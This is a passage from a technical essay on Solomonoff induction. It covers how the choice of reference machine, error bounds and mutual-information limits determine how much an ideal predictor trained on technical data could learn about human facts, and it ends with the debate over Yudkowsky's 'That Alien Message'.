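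The length of the data also limits M's total surprise. One of M's hypotheses is a fair coin, which gives one bit of surprise for every bit of data, so M's total surprise on a gigabyte of files can't be much more than eight billion bits. The total surprise of a predictor of technical files therefore never has to include all the bits needed to describe the history of the universe, or even of humanity. For the same reason, a low total surprise on those files doesn't show that the predictor has learned that history.

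### A machine with an encyclopedia built in

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, and the interpreter that lets one machine run another's programs can be any length. For example, we can build a new machine from an ordinary reference machine U and an encyclopedia of human facts a billion bits long. The new machine starts by reading the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program exactly as U would. If the bit is 0, it does the same but gives the program the encyclopedia as an extra input.

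The new machine is universal, since it can run any of U's programs with one extra bit. But the hypothesis that the world is as the encyclopedia describes it now takes only one bit plus a few instructions, while it might take hundreds of millions of bits on U. An ideal inferrer that uses the new machine has a detailed picture of human beings before it reads any files.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a lemma that makes the construction general. Averaging any universal mixture with any environment it includes, with half the weight on each, gives another universal mixture. Its total surprise exceeds that of the favoured environment by at most one bit, and no other hypothesis loses more than one bit compared with the original mixture. The favoured environment can also be one that describes humans wrongly. An inferrer with a false encyclopedia built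 in would start out confident of its errors and remain so until the data contradicted them.

A machine can also weaken the bound for every sequence. Leike and Hutter describe one whose programs must all begin with an m-bit string before the useful part. Every program on this machine is longer than m bits, so the bound doesn't rule out m mistakes on any sequence, even an endless run of zeros.

Most of Leike and Hutter's paper concerns AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses a universal mixture to choose actions that bring reward. They give AIXI a prior in which departing from a prescribed course of action probably means no further reward. The agent keeps to that course as long as it brings reasonably high reward, so it never tests the belief, and the belief never weakens. Pure prediction is safer because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and Leike and Hutter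 acknowledge that changing the universal machine alters its number of errors only by a constant.

That constant matters a great deal for a single fact. Let A and B be two reference machines. Suppose A can run B's programs with an interpreter of a bits, and B can run A's with an interpreter of b bits. Then $M_A$ gives every string at least $2^{-a}$ times the probability that $M_B$ gives it, and $M_B$ gives every string at least $2^{-b}$ times the probability that $M_A$ gives it. The prediction of y after x is the ratio of the probabilities of xy and x, so both factors enter:

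$$M_A(y\mid x)\;\ge\;2^{-(a+b)}\,M_B(y\mid x).$$

If both interpreters are 100 bits long, this inequality allows the two predictors to disagree about y by a factor of $2^{200}$, whatever the data x. Singling out one possibility in a million takes only about 20 bits, so one predictor may start by giving that possibility a probability of one half while the other gives it one in a million, even though both are universal.

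### Whether a natural machine settles it

The most common reply is Rathmanner and Hutter's appeal to a "natural" machine, a term that still has no rigorous definition.

Leike and Hutter consider a test that might replace the missing definition. It accepts a new machine only if the new machine and a standard one can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The encyclopedia machine passes half of this test, since it needs only one extra bit to run U's programs. It fails the other half badly, because U can run the encyclopedia machine's programs only with an interpreter that contains the encyclopedia. But Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the test only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine, which someone still has to make.

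They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a standard universal machine. He turned the lengths of interpreters into probabilities of moving from one universal machine to another, then looked for weights on the machines that these moves would leave unchanged, but no such weights exist.

Averaging over all the machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* defines a predictor that spreads its starting weight across all universal machines. The paper proves that every such predictor is an ordinary universal predictor for some machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

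In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) more boldly proposes the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. The laws of physics add nothing to a message's complexity, because they are part of the machine, but accidents still add to it. Özkural accepts that a bad choice of machine could inflate errors prohibitively when data are scarce, and he presents his own choice as objective. But he also says that prior information about human-scale or artificial problems has to go into a separate memory bank, since those problems would otherwise be infeasible.

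The memory bank brings back the encyclopedia openly, which is an improvement because anyone can ask what the ideal inferrer would conclude with the bank empty. The lengths of short programs still aren't objective in practice because, as he acknowledges, physicists don't yet have a complete description of the universe's lowest-level computation.

Requiring a natural machine rules out large amounts of planted knowledge, but not small amounts. A test that allows interpreters of up to 1,000 bits excludes the billion-bit encyclopedia, but it can't exclude a machine with 500 bits of human facts built in if the rest of that machine's interpreter is short. To exclude a machine with 20 bits built in, the limit would have to be smaller than the difference we would expect between two ordinary programming languages, which were designed by people with human habits of notation.

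An advantage of a simple machine is that, if nothing about humans is built into it, two programs that differ only in the recorded outcome of one accident should have nearly the same length, so neither outcome starts with a much higher probability. But nobody has proved how small the difference in length is, and a difference of ten bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about a thousand. A natural machine probably gives roughly the right bit count for a fact that takes several hundred bits to specify, but for a 20-bit fact, the choice between two equally natural machines could account for most of the count.

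### Whether more data settles it

The other reply is that the starting weights stop mattering as data accumulate. In any computable environment, the predictions of every universal predictor converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to one another.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply conflicts with another standard one. When critics object that nobody can compute M, defenders answer that computable approximations exist. But these approximations don't always converge with one another, so a defender can't rely on both replies. The dilemma applies to learners that someone could build, but the convergence result still holds for the ideal inferrer, which has unlimited computation by definition.

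The result still implies little about a single fact. Sterkenburg explains that the constant between machines looks harmless only if one fixes the two machines first and then lets the data grow. The complexity per symbol then becomes the same on both. If the machines disagree by 100 bits over a million symbols, the difference per symbol is one ten-thousandth of a bit. But all 100 bits may concern one fact about humans, and averaging over a million symbols of algebra would hide the disagreement.

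Two predictors come to agree about a fact faster when the data contain more evidence about it. Suppose one initially gives the fact a probability of one half and the other gives it one in a million. If a file states the fact, the first predictor's surprise is one bit and the second's is 20, and they agree from then on. If each file carries a hundredth of a bit of evidence, the second predictor needs about 2,000 files to reach even odds. If the files carry no evidence, the disagreement never shrinks. This is compatible with the convergence theorem, which covers predictions of the symbols that arrive, not beliefs about matters that never affect them.

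More data therefore removes the reference machine's influence only where the data would have revealed the fact anyway. When there is little evidence, whether the ideal inferrer would know a 20-bit fact about humans depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice matters much less for a billion bits of facts, because a few hundred bits more or less hardly change the amount of evidence the inferrer needs.

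## Bounds for the part of the data that concerns humans

Solomonoff's bound limits M's total error over the whole sequence. If a terabyte of technical files contains a single page about a person, M could get that page entirely wrong and still be far below the limit. Some later results limit the errors M can still make after it has read certain data, and others limit its errors on chosen symbols, such as the answers to questions about people.

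### Errors still to come

Suppose the ideal inferrer has read data x and is about to read y. If x contains a lot of information about the environment, few errors should remain, so a natural guess is that the conditional complexity K(μ|x) limits M's excess surprise on y. Chernov and colleagues prove that this is nearly right. Writing ℓ(x) for the length of x, they show that

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{M(y\mid x)}\;\le\;K(\mu\mid x)+K(\ell(x)),$$

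up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine. Multiplied by ln 2, the right-hand side also limits the expected total squared error after x, counting the errors for all symbols.

The proof adapts the first step of Solomonoff's. Consider a predictor that copies M for the first l symbols, which make up x, and then starts again with new weights, giving each hypothesis ν a weight of $2^{-K(\nu\mid x)}$. A program that contains the number l can approximate this predictor from below, so M includes the predictor with a weight of about $2^{-K(l)}$. After the restart, the true environment has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu\mid x)}$. Up to a constant factor, therefore,

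$$M(xy)\;\ge\;2^{-K(l)}\,2^{-K(\mu\mid x)}\,M(x)\,\mu(y\mid x),$$

and dividing by M(x) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The endlessly repeated picture shows how much this can lower the bound. For a patternless picture of 6,291,456 bits, Solomonoff's bound allows about that many errors. Chernov and colleagues note that interesting pictures are often only 10 to 100 times less complex, so the bound would still allow at least tens of thousands of errors.

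Let x be the first picture. With x as input, a program needs only a few instructions to keep showing the same picture, so K(μ|x) is a small constant. K(ℓ(x)) is also a small constant, because x is a single symbol long. The squared errors from the second picture onwards therefore add up to at most a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the pictures. The first picture adds at most 2 to the total.

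The saving depends on M seeing the picture. If M found out only whether its guess was right, it might have to try all $2^{6{,}291{,}456}$ possible pictures. A system that gets only pass-or-fail marks on questions about people is in a similar position when each question has a huge number of possible answers.

### Why the length of the past matters

The extra term K(ℓ(x)) is usually small. For a terabyte of data, which is about 8 trillion bits, specifying the length takes roughly 50 bits, or fewer if the number is round. But the term can't be removed altogether, as the sequence of l zeros followed by endless ones shows.

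Let x be the l zeros. A short program given x can count its symbols and then start printing ones, so K(μ|x) is a small constant. Yet M's log loss on the first 1 is still about K(l) bits. The conditional complexity is low only because x ends exactly where the zeros end, so its length reveals l.

The same example shows why conditional complexity can't replace the weights that Bayes' rule produces. After l zeros, the hypothesis that the ones start now has a weight of about $2^{-K(l)}$, although its complexity given x is close to zero. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls the mismatch strange and considers it highly important to rescue the property in some form, because weak bounds for his ideal agent AIXI could then become useful.

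Large errors can also follow a very unlikely past. Suppose a fair coin lands on zero l times in a row, where l is a million. M then gives a 1 a probability of only about $2^{-K(l)}$, while the true probability is still one half. The expected excess surprise on the next toss is about half of K(l). The fair coin has a complexity K(μ) of only a few bits, so K(μ) no longer limits future errors after such a past. Solomonoff's theorem still holds because it bounds the average error, and a fair coin produces such a run so rarely that it adds almost nothing to that average.

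### How typical the past is

Chernov and colleagues' second bound replaces the length of x with a measure of how typical x is. The *randomness deficiency* of x is

$$d_\mu(x)=\log_2\frac{M(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

If this number is large, x has some regularity that the true environment makes very unlikely, as with the million zeros from a fair coin. The bound is then

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{M(y\mid x)}\;\le\;K_*(\mu\mid x)+K(\lceil d_\mu(x)\rceil),$$

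again up to a constant. Here $K_*$ is a stricter kind of conditional complexity. The program may read x from the beginning, but it can't find out where x ends, and it must give the same answer for every continuation of x. This prevents it from getting information out of the place where someone cut the data. It also means that $K_*$ never increases as x grows, whereas the ordinary conditional complexity can.

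For most data the second term stays small however long x is. The inequality that starts Solomonoff's proof implies that the deficiency can't fall below −K(μ), and the chance that it reaches 10 is at most about one in a thousand. If K(μ) is a billion bits, the deficiency almost always rounds to a whole number between minus a billion and ten. Writing that number down takes about 30 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends.

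Sometimes the improvement is much larger. One example is a block of n zeros and a 1, repeated forever, where x is the first block. The first bound gives K(n), which is about 50 bits if n is an arbitrary number near a trillion. The 1 marks the end of the block within the data, so a program can read off n without knowing where x ends, and $K_*$ is a small constant. The deficiency is about −50, which takes only around ten bits to specify. For l zeros followed by endless ones, however, the second bound is no better than the first, because the zeros contain no such mark and $K_*$ is about K(l).

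### From technical data to the first human data

Let x be a terabyte of technical files, and let y be a collection of private letters that the ideal inferrer reads next. A remark by Chernov and colleagues makes their first bound especially useful here. Instead of the complexity of the whole environment given x, it is enough to count the complexity of the process that produces the later data. The source of the algebra and the code may be enormously complex, or not computable at all, without adding anything. What the ideal inferrer still has to learn is

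$$K(\text{human part}\mid\text{technical data}),$$

plus about 50 bits for the length of the technical data.

As an invented example, suppose that a program for the process behind the letters would take ten million bits if written from scratch. Two million describe spelling, grammar, the calendar and the names of cities, all of which also occur in code comments and time-zone tables. The other eight million describe families, illness, money and manners, and have no trace in the files. M's excess surprise on the letters is then at most about eight million bits. Events that the process leaves to chance, such as whose aunt fell ill in which week, add further surprise.

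The ideal inferrer can't do much better than this. The gap between −log M(x) and K(x) grows only logarithmically with the length of x, so the negative log of the probability M gives a file y after x is close to K(y|x). If the letters record eight million bits that no short program could extract from the technical files, the ideal inferrer has to take in about eight million bits from the letters, and more files about algebra wouldn't reduce that amount.

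The technical data might also contain a file that describes some of the human data. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that begins with a program for π and continues with the digits of π. If the program is l bits long and has no pattern, Solomonoff's bound allows about l errors, while the new bound allows only about K(l) after the program has been observed. Similarly, suppose the technical files include a company's 100,000-bit style guide, and the later data consist of decisions by reviewers who follow it exactly. The conditional complexity is then at most the few dozen bits needed to point to the guide and apply it.

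For a single 20-bit fact, the bound is too coarse to be very useful. The 50 bits for the length exceed the size of the fact itself, and the constant for the reference machine may be even larger. Some of these extra bits are needed because the system doesn't know when the subject will change. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes two ways to supply background knowledge z: placing it before the data or putting it on a separate input tape of the reference machine. With a separate tape, each hypothesis can start with a weight of $2^{-K(\nu\mid z)}$. The limit on squared error is then K(μ|z) ln 2, with no term for length. A restricted system that suddenly receives a letter among its usual files is in the first situation, with z placed before the data, because it has no signal that the technical part is over.

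Engineers can measure something similar in real systems. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The conditional complexity is the same length when the program can use a trained model's weights. These minimum lengths are uncomputable, so they looked for short programs that adapt three open language models to mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Each program's length includes the script and any data or extra weights it contains, but not the standard Python libraries, which count as part of the reference machine.

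Programs of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. The researchers found that a model fresh from its main training on text often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score, while a version of it trained further for use as an assistant reached the same score with far shorter programs.

These figures can't substitute for the letters, because the models had learned from general text, which contains a lot about people. Repeating the measurement with a task about human behaviour, on a model trained only on technical data, would give an upper limit on what that model still lacks.

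### Predicting only some of the symbols

Human data may also be scattered through the technical data instead of coming after it. Suppose the sequence consists of source-code files, each followed by a one-bit label, which is 1 if a reviewer accepted the file and 0 if not. The same reviewer labels every file, and accepts a file exactly when none of its lines is longer than 80 characters. A program for this rule might take k = 100 bits. The files come from thousands of programmers, and a program for the process that produces them might take billions of bits.

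Solomonoff's bound is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn labels for files, because K(μ) also includes the complexity of the distribution over the files. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of labelling video files as black-and-white or colour. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic probability distribution over films is likely to be very complex, and they doubt that "realistic measure" has a clear meaning.

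The usual proof would solve the problem if M included a hybrid hypothesis that predicts the files exactly as M does and the labels by the reviewer's rule. If the hybrid had a weight of $2^{-k}$, M's total surprise could exceed the hybrid's by at most k bits. Both give the files the same probabilities, and the hybrid's surprise on the labels is zero, so M's surprise on the labels would be at most k bits, however complex the files were.

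But M doesn't include the hybrid, because the mixture contains only hypotheses that programs can compute or approximate from below. M's prediction for a file is a ratio of two quantities, and a program can approximate each of them only from below. As both approximations rise, the ratio can go up or down, so no program approximates it from below.

Hutter raised the question in his book on universal AI and again in his 2009 list of open problems, using a simple example. In a sequence of bits, each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it, and the bits in odd positions follow no computable pattern. He wrote that every child would soon predict the bits in even positions perfectly, but it was unknown whether Solomonoff's method would. He could say only that noise from a computable random source would not stop the method from learning to predict them.

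*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that the method works in the limit. The result covers any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and sometimes abstains, and any sequence on which its predictions are always right. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions, M's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at those positions. The paper's motivating example was a stream of images of handwritten characters, each followed by the character's code. A simple rule may connect image and code even if the images have no simple description.

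A computer can detect the first point where a program's output breaks the rule and cut off the output there, so the proof can convert every rule-breaking program into one that prints a finite string and stops. Programs that stop after a given string have to specify where it ends, and as the string grows, their share of the total weight of programs whose output begins with that string tends to zero. The probability of a break at the next step therefore also tends to zero.

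The result holds only when M is normalised. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of repeated bits on which the unnormalised probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1, because some of the weight always goes to programs that print nothing further. They found this surprising, since other results about M's predictions didn't seem to depend on normalisation. The unnormalised probability stays above some fixed positive number, so M can still be used for guessing.

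One step of the proof relied on a theorem that four logicians had communicated privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version. Without that theorem, there were also no figures for the speed of convergence. Lattimore and colleagues thought it might be possible to show that the errors on the selected bits total at most about the complexity of the rule.

### Errors that shrink but never add up

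Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed in November 2026 that no such limit exists. Even if the reviewer rejects every file, there are sequences of files for which the sum of M's probabilities for the wrong label is infinite. The sum grows very slowly. It repeatedly reaches log N divided by log log N, up to a constant factor, where N is the number of files. This ratio is only about 5 for a million files and 8 for a trillion.

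The proof uses a game between two players. Alice represents hypotheses in the mixture that break the rule, and Bob represents the predictor. The game simplifies each file to one bit, so a history is a string such as 01. Alice places weight on a history if she wants the rule to break right after it, and her weights can total at most one. Bob also has a total of one, which he divides among the histories as they branch, so his weights on 00 and 01 can't add up to more than his weight on 0. Both players can raise their weights but never lower them. The error at a history is Alice's weight there divided by Bob's, and Bob tries to keep the sum of the errors along every path at or below 1.

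Alice opens with 1/4 on history 0 and 1/4 on history 00. Bob needs at least 1/2 on history 0 to survive. If he puts more than 1/2 there, he has less than 1/2 left for history 1, so Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on history 1 and the error there exceeds 1. If he puts exactly 1/2 on history 0, all of it has to go on to 00. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01, where Bob can put at most another 1/2. The errors along that path are at least 1/4 and 1, so their sum is at least 5/4 and Alice wins.

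Bob could have kept every sum to 1 if he had known all of Alice's weights in advance. He loses because he has to commit while hers are still rising, the same difficulty that kept the hybrid hypothesis out of the mixture. By nesting such traps, Alice can push the sum past any limit s, but the length of the histories she needs grows exponentially with s. The infinite sum therefore grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

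Large errors are still rare. Bob has a strategy that keeps the number of errors between $2^{-i}$ and twice that below $i(i+1)2^i$ on every path. Those errors can contribute up to $2i(i+1)$ to the plain sum, which grows with $i$. If we square each error first, they contribute at most $4i(i+1)/2^i$, and these bounds add up to 32 over all $i$. Any power $γ$ greater than 1 also gives a finite bound, which grows as $γ$ approaches 1.

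If the sum of squared errors is finite, the label to which M assigns the highest probability is wrong only finitely often. Each time it is wrong, M has given the wrong label a probability of at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the sum, so the number of wrong guesses is at most four times the sum. The sum of the unsquared errors is infinite because of a long tail of small errors.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe strange behavior in that tail. For some sequences of files, M becomes nearly certain that the reviewer will reject the next file, yet the probability, computed as the files arrive, that the reviewer rejects every later file is zero. They add that any computable random process produces such a sequence with probability zero. If a computable process generates both files and labels, Solomonoff's own theorem also bounds the expected sum of errors on the labels by K(μ) ln 2, but μ then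 includes the source of the files.

### From exponential to polynomial limits

The limit on higher powers has a serious weakness, because it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. Bob's strategy depends on the rule, so M gives it a weight of only about $2^{-k}$, where k is the length of the rule's program in bits, and M's errors can be about $2^k$ times as large as Bob's. For a general pattern, the limit on the sum of γ-th powers is of the order of $k^{2\gamma}2^{\gamma k}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial limit is possible in general.

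Researchers have found a bound for the human part of the data in the case of classification, where every file gets a label and the rule that produces it runs within a fixed computable time limit. The method adapts a standard way of learning by majority vote. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits. For each file, Bob follows the label that most of the remaining rules give. The rules in the minority move to another group, at most half as large. The true rule can therefore change groups fewer than 20 times, and Bob has to divide his weight among 20 groups instead of a million rules. The time limit lets him list the candidate rules without waiting forever for one that never outputs a label.

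The resulting limit is on the order of $k^{1+\gamma}(\log k)^{2\gamma}$. It doesn't depend on the complexity of the files, which can come from any source, computable or not.

Changing the predictor gives a much better limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider an online version of M that takes each file as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its hypotheses are rules for labels, so the original proof works without a hybrid, and the plain sum of its errors is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. The following figures are for the 100-bit rule and leave out constant factors, which could be large for the two middle rows.

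| Predictor | What is added up over the labels | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| M, reading files and labels | errors | none |
| M, any computable pattern | squared errors | about $10^{68}$ |
| M, classification within a time limit | squared errors | about 2 billion |
| Online version, labels only | errors | about 69 |

The online version can handle a reviewer who is sometimes inconsistent. Chernov and colleagues had already noted in 2007 that Solomonoff's limit on squared error holds unchanged if μ gives only the probability of each label for a given file. Lattimore and colleagues left the case of noisy labels open for M itself.

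Other researchers have tried to allow hypotheses that predict only part of the data. An Alignment Forum post, *subsequence induction draft*, lets each program predict only some of the bits and treats it as making the same predictions as the whole mixture on the rest. This adds the missing hybrid by design. The draft doesn't include its proof, and the method works only under a very restrictive condition on computing time.

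*Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) treats a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, for example all those under which every even bit repeats the bit before it. It constructs a forecaster that, under certain conditions, learns any true hypothesis of this kind from a countable list. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a reason to want such hypotheses. It chooses the odd bits of such a sequence using M's own predictions, and at infinitely many even positions M's probability for the correct bit is at least a fixed amount below 1. The guarantee from 2011 therefore doesn't extend to every version of Solomonoff induction.

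The results on classification mean that a restricted system can learn a simple human habit even from complex technical files. Filling the files with harder mathematics or more varied code raises K(μ) but leaves the reviewer's rule at 100 bits. The online version would guess wrong at most about 100 times before it learned the rule, however complex the files were. Nobody has to attach the labels on purpose. The time zone in a file's change history, or the choice between tabs and spaces, can serve as a label if the rest of the record determines it.

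The number of files this takes depends, as before, on how often the competing rules disagree. If the reviewer's limit might be either 80 or 100 characters, only files whose longest line has between 81 and 100 characters can distinguish the two. If one file in a thousand is like that, the ideal inferrer will need to read a thousand labelled files on average to find one.

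## Facts about humans that the data never show

Suppose that none of the reviewer's files has a longest line of 81 to 100 characters. Each file then gets the same label whether the limit is 80 or 100 characters, so the ideal inferrer can predict the labels correctly forever without learning which limit the reviewer applies. This ignorance adds nothing to the error that Solomonoff's theorem bounds, because every prediction is right.

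A reasoner can predict data perfectly without learning facts that don't affect the data. A table of prime numbers is identical whether a left-handed or a right-handed person typed it, so a reasoner who predicts every entry learns nothing about the typist's handedness. Prediction error is therefore the wrong measure of how much technical data can reveal about people.

### Mutual information

Let F be a fact, such as which limit the reviewer applies, and let D be the data. The uncertainty in F, written H(F), is the expected surprise on learning it. If F is one of 2^20 equally likely alternatives (about a million), H(F) is 20 bits. H(F|D) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading D. The *mutual information* is the difference between them, which is the number of bits about F that a reader of D can expect to gain:

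$$I(F;D)=H(F)-H(F\mid D)=H(D)-H(D\mid F).$$

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) derives the second equality, which means that D reveals as much about F as F reveals about D. So if knowing the reviewer's limit doesn't help someone predict the labels, the labels can't reveal the limit.

The equation also implies that the gain can't exceed the uncertainty in the fact or the uncertainty in the data, because the remaining uncertainties can't be negative. A yes-or-no label therefore provides at most one bit about any fact, and a label that the inferrer could already predict with certainty provides none.

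These limits apply to averages, so a single observation can increase uncertainty. To adapt an example from Grünwald and Vitányi, suppose the inferrer is 99% sure that one person wrote a program. In 98 cases out of 100, the formatting stays consistent and the inferrer becomes certain of this. In the other two, the formatting changes halfway through, and the probability of a single author falls to one half. The uncertainty starts at 0.08 bits and rises to 1 bit if the formatting changes, but the average over all cases falls to 0.02 bits.

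### Why processing the data adds nothing

If an analysis depends on F only through D, its result can't have more mutual information with F than D does, however clever the analysis is. This is the *data-processing inequality*. A fixed procedure gives each possible D one result, so it can only rename the possibilities, which leaves the information unchanged, or merge some of them, which can lose information but not add any.

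*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) proves a similar law for individual strings, without assuming any probabilities. The information that two strings x and y share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Levin shows that no computable processing of x can increase this by more than a constant, and compares trying to do so to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

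The constant depends on the program that does the processing. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, a program q can add at most about K(q) bits, because q might contain information about y. A 20-bit fact fits easily into a program, just as it fits into a reference machine with a built-in encyclopedia. Random guessing can also add information, but the chance of gaining d bits this way is at most about $2^{-d}$. For a 20-bit fact, that limit is about one in a million, which is also the chance of guessing the fact at random.

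Grünwald and Vitányi quote Kolmogorov's example of a limit to such information. A map conveys a great deal about a region, but the microscopic structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the microscopic structure of the ground. Examining the map under a stronger microscope would produce more data, but only about the map's own material.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that these laws describe observers with unlimited computation and mislead us about real learners. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and a simple learning algorithm, so by the classical measures it gained almost no information. They argue that computing does create usable information for a learner with limited computation.

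The objection doesn't affect the ideal inferrer, which can work out every consequence of the rules at once. It also applies only to facts that the rules determine. No amount of self-play could reveal who was world chess champion in 1972.

### From bits to the chance of a wrong answer

Mutual information counts bits, but someone worried about a restricted system may care more about how often it could name the right alternative. *Fano's inequality*, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, connects the two. If F is one of M equally likely alternatives, any method of guessing F from D has

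$$P(\text{wrong})\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(F;D)+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the inequality in two steps. Learning whether a guess is right removes at most one bit of uncertainty. If the guess is wrong, at most log₂ M bits remain, where M is the number of alternatives. With a million alternatives, log₂ M is about 20, so the average uncertainty left after seeing the data is at most 1 + 20 × P(wrong). If the data supplied 5 of the 20 bits, 15 remain, so the chance of error is at least 14/20, or 70%.

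The chance of error can be much higher than that, depending on what the five bits reveal. If they always narrow the million alternatives to a group of 32,768, a guess is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. If the data instead reveal the exact fact one time in four and nothing otherwise, they still provide five bits on average, but the chance of error is 75%.

Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for guesses that only need to be close, which are easier to get right. If a guess counts as correct when the truth is among 1,024 alternatives near it, the 20 in the denominator becomes 10, and the minimum chance of error with 5 bits falls from 70% to 40%. For yes-or-no facts, the simple formula is useless because it gives a negative minimum. The full version shows that a tenth of a bit about an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact leaves at least a 32% chance of error.

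Scarlett and Cevher show that if records are independent of one another once F is known, together they contain at most the sum of the information about F that each contains separately. At 0.01 bit per record, learning a 20-bit fact with certainty takes at least 2,000 records. Accepting a 10% chance of error reduces the minimum to 1,700, and a 50% chance reduces it to 900.

These numbers are minimums and may not be enough. Suppose each record has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stating the fact and otherwise gives no information about it, which again averages 0.01 bit per record. After 2,000 records, there is a 63% chance that at least one has stated the fact, and reaching 99% takes about 9,200 records. The fact could also appear in the first record, because the limit applies to averages.

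Without the independence condition, records can reveal much more together than separately. Suppose one file contains 20 random bits, and a second contains the 20 bits of the fact, flipped wherever the first has a 1. Each file alone reveals nothing about the fact, but anyone who has both can recover all 20 bits.

### Odds that never change

This form of Fano's inequality assumes that the alternatives start out equally likely. If the prior strongly favours one, the inferrer can be confident without any data.

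Suppose that two possible worlds give all technical data exactly the same probabilities but differ in some fact about people. If the program for one world is 10 bits longer, the simpler world starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number at every step, so the odds remain 1,024 to 1 no matter how much technical data the reasoner sees.

The weighted sum M has one term for each way of assigning probabilities to the data, so the two worlds share a term. To ask about the fact, we have to imagine that the next symbol would reveal it. The worlds then become different hypotheses, and M gives the simpler one's answer a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. That confidence comes entirely from the prior. An ideal inferrer whose reference machine makes the other program 10 bits shorter will be just as confident of the opposite answer, and no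 amount of technical data will bring the two inferrers closer.

The prior may be right. If the fact follows from simple laws, the simpler world is a reasonable guess. But if an accident of history determined the fact, a prior with no built-in information about humans should give roughly even odds.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known dispute about how much a superior reasoner could learn from a little data began with *That Alien Message* (May 2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. The story is set in a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. After a month and a half, the changes amount to 4,194,304 bits of data.

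Researchers notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and that the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits. They arrange the message as a grid. Years later, two theories of the grid survive, and in one of them it is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives after ten years and is consistent with small movements of these objects. The third grid shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to revise their laws. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected.

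The people in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent its human makers. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, he adds, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

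Yudkowsky himself says that there are theoretical limits, and that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. If every hypothesis makes a definite prediction, and those that predict a 1 have total probability p, then a 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half, although a surprising bit can still eliminate almost all of the remaining probability.

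He also states that a bit can't convey anything about a quantity if the two have exactly zero correlation across the worlds the reasoner considers probable. "Independent" would be more accurate than "uncorrelated". For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then X and X² have zero correlation in the statistical sense, but learning that X² is 0 tells the reasoner that X is 0.

The halving limit does not refute the claim about the apple. Three webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels in 24-bit colour take up about 22 million bits. Even if compression removed 99% of this, about 220,000 bits would remain, more than Hutter's estimate of 16,000 to 160,000 bits for a program containing the known laws of physics. Most of the remaining bits, however, would describe the apple's blemishes, the lighting and the noise in the camera's sensor, and the dispute is about how many of them bear on gravity.

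### What the frames leave undecided

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023. He reads the passage as claiming that three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable.

He grants that the laws of physics are short enough to write down and that the first few images eliminate a great many possible worlds. An AI might infer from two images, between which the apple has turned slightly, that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object. Three frames could show that its speed changes. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 centimetres further in each frame interval than in the one before, which is several pixels if the picture covers a metre from side to side. But any three positions along a line fit some constant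 acceleration, so the AI would need a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant.

After that, each frame adds less. titotal asks what a twenty-first frame could add if twenty have already established how the apple falls. He also notes that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera captures hardly any more useful information than a toy one. The limits on mutual information support him, because a frame that the inferrer can predict almost perfectly can't reveal much about anything. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the grids after the third contain little that is new.

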